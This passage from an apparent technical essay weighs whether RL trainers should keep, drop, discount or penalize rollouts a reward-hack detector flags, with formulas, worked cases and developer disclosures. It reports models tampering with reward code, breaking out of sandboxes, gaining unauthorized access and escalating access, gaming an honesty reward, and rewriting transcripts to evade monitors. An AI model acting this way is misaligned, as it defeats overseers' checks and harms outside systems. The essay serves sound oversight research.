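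On a hard prompt, where m is close to zero, dropping is best for nearly every rollout too suspicious to keep. On an easy prompt, there may be no level of suspicion at which dropping is best. The result of gradient weighting always falls between those of keeping and dropping, so it is never the best option here, as with Chow's rule.

A penalty equal to the reward would beat the discount wherever the discount beats dropping, because it pushes the same way but harder. However, the calculation so far leaves out the costs of punishment itself, such as blame on sound steps and pressure to evade the detector. If each unit of negative advantage also does harm E, punishing a rollout beats dropping it only when

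p > (V + E)/(V + H)

If E is larger than H, this threshold is above 1 and punishment is never worthwhile. A developer who relies on one detector for both trivial and serious misbehavior may therefore be better off not using it to punish the trivial kind.

H is the hardest quantity to estimate, because the harm may extend well beyond the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real training environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. But every environment in the experiment was hackable, so the result gives little idea of how much harm a hack rate of 2 percent would cause.

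V is easier to measure, at least on a small scale. A trainer can drop honest successes at random in a trial run and see how much performance falls.

### Two worked cases

The two examples here use illustrative values of H, with V = 1 in both, also chosen for illustration. Padding answers with needless follow-up questions is a mild shortcut, with H = 0.5. Tampering with the code that grades the task has H = 19. Both examples assume the detector with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, leave out the extra term E, and use the hack rate among accepted rollouts.

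| | Padding | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Keep if p is below | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Flagged, hack rate 2% (p = 0.27) | Keep | Discount if the other rollouts average above 0.73, otherwise drop |
| Flagged, hack rate 30% (p = 0.89) | Discount if the other rollouts average above 0.11, otherwise drop | Discount if the other rollouts average above 0.11, otherwise drop |
| Unflagged, hack rate 30% (p = 0.04) | Keep | Keep |
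| Hack rate at which even unflagged rollouts are too risky to keep | 95% | 33% |

In the padding case, discounting every flagged rollout from the start would be a mistake. At a hack rate of 2 percent, a flagged rollout would get a reward of 0.73. If the other rollouts on the same prompt averaged 0.8, training would penalize a rollout that is worth keeping.

In the tampering case, no rollout is safe to keep once hacks exceed a third of accepted rollouts, so the trainer should stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint. Accounting for the harm from punishment also changes the result early in the run. With E = 5, punishment is worthwhile only above p = 0.30, so at a hack rate of 2 percent the trainer should drop flagged rollouts on every prompt.

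### Implementation

A trainer who wants to discourage suspicious successes has to change the reward, not the gradient weight. With standard GRPO, the trainer should calculate the standard deviation from the original rewards so that dividing by it doesn't cancel the discount. If a group contains six failures and two hacks whose rewards are discounted to 0.5, each hack has an advantage of +0.87 instead of +1.73. A trainer who drops or down-weights rollouts should leave the rewards alone and recompute the baseline with the new weights.

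To guard against over-screening, the trainer can cap the share of each batch it drops. With the example detector, a drop rate of 25 percent corresponds to a hack rate of about 24 percent, which is already a reason to investigate. When a batch exceeds the cap, the trainer should skip the update and audit some of the flagged rollouts, because putting them back to meet the cap would reinforce likely hacks. When a batch stays within the cap, the trainer can multiply the learning rate by the share of rollouts kept. Scaling the loss instead would have little effect, because Adam would mostly cancel the scaling.

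At least one detector should not affect the reward or which rollouts the trainer drops. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against the hacks a developer observes may push a model toward hacks that are harder to notice. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says the company separates its data much like the usual training, validation and test sets. Monitoring and audits act as the test set. When they reveal a problem, the company builds a small evaluation that recreates it, uses that evaluation to develop a fix, and draws the training data from a third source.

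The reserved detector should use a different kind of evidence from the detector used in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine frontier judge models overlap so much that the nine are worth only about two independent votes. If the training detector is a judge, then a probe or a set of hidden tests would probably be a better check than another judge.

Dropped rollouts don't appear in the loss, so the trainer should store them separately, along with their prompts, rewards, suspicion scores, detector version and probability of being audited. The trainer can then rescore them with a better detector and check whether most came from hard prompts.

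It takes many runs to show that a treatment works reliably. If a treatment fails in a third of runs, three successes in a row will happen 30 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent would take 29 successful runs in a row. Most developers can't repeat a large run even three times, so they would have to use smaller models or short branches from one checkpoint. The final test should also vary the details of the loophole. *Steering RL Training* always named the test function run_tests() in training but chose from ten similar names in evaluation, so a model couldn't be scored as a hacker just for repeating a memorized name.

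### Warning signs

| Sign | Possible meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The drop rate rises | Hacks are spreading, or the detector is flagging more honest rollouts | Audit flagged rollouts. Precision should rise in the first case and fall in the second. |
| Scores bunch just below the cutoff | The policy has learned to get past the cutoff | Compare the scores with those from early in the run and with the reserved detector's |
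| Recall falls on audited rollouts | The policy has found hacks that the detector misses | Read the missed hacks and retrain the detector |
| The false positive rate rises on audited rollouts | Honest responses have changed, perhaps by getting longer | Recalibrate, and stop penalizing flags in the meantime |
| Flags become rarer while reward rises | The policy is improving, or it is evading the detector | Audit unflagged successes |
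| Most dropped rollouts come from hard prompts | The policy is losing its rarest honest successes | Audit those prompts first and calibrate by difficulty |

Overall accuracy does not distinguish missed hacks from false flags. In *Steering RL Training*, the probe was only 80 percent accurate during the penalty runs, yet the model did not learn to hack in any of them. Each run contained at most three hacks, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false flags. The same accuracy would be much more worrying if the errors were missed hacks.

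Combining two signals can help date the start of hacking. Wang and colleagues dated it to the first step at which two smoothed signals had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the reward without the judge's added bias, and the share of high-scoring responses that used the shortcut. Across the 12 pairs of thresholds they tried, the dates fell within 46 steps of each other in five of the six runs where hacking occurred, but were up to 142 steps apart in the sixth. A trainer without the unbiased reward could use the average audited reward instead, but would still need to know which shortcut to count.

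### What developers disclose

Anthropic's published practice relies more on repairing training environments than on adjusting individual rollouts. As of April 2026, the company did not directly penalize what its reinforcement learning monitors flagged. When the monitors found a reward hack, staff looked for the cause, such as a wrong reward or a loophole, and fixed it. The company did use the same monitoring tools to filter data for supervised fine-tuning, which amounts to dropping suspicious samples.

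Anthropic's tests of those monitors support this caution. For about 90 percent of the kinds of reward hack tested, a key component caught the hack often enough to rate it as severe, which doesn't mean it caught 90 percent of individual hacks. The misses included some hacks that completed only the graded part of a task and one in which a confident wrong answer persuaded the grader. Mythos Preview also rewrote transcripts of detected hacks to make them less noticeable. With one attempt, it lowered detection rates by 1 to 60 percent, but no hack fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40 percent of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor. Using the same monitor to penalize samples in training would make the test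 more realistic, since training would then reward successful evasion.

Anthropic does penalize unwanted actions in environments built to elicit them. It added these environments after Mythos Preview took such actions in early internal use, including escalating its own access. The environments give no reward for completing the task, so the model gains nothing by misbehaving more discreetly. This lowers E, the extra harm from punishment.

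In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic restored a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviors and changed the environments before resuming training. A rollback removes the reinforcement that hacks have already received, while dropping or penalizing later rollouts does not.

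By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for reward hacks, broken tasks or configuration errors. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The same mistake would make calibration less accurate, because calibration treats the reviewers' verdicts as the truth.

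Anthropic paused its riskier training environments again for several weeks in the summer, after models in cybersecurity tests gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company told Axios that the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Anthropic designed the new training classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it, but did not explain how in its August post. In September, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

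OpenAI handles the most serious flags by pausing the activity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's internal activations at every token and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This rule makes sense when H is very large, because even a small chance of a real violation then outweighs the lost training time. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers.

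For ordinary training, OpenAI says it is improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behavior, which suggests a discount or penalty. OpenAI doesn't say in the post how much reward a suspicious rollout loses or whether some rollouts are discarded. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

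Google avoids penalizing a model's written reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa. This practice still allows penalties based on the model's actions or final answer, and it keeps the reasoning available as evidence for a detector that has no effect on training.
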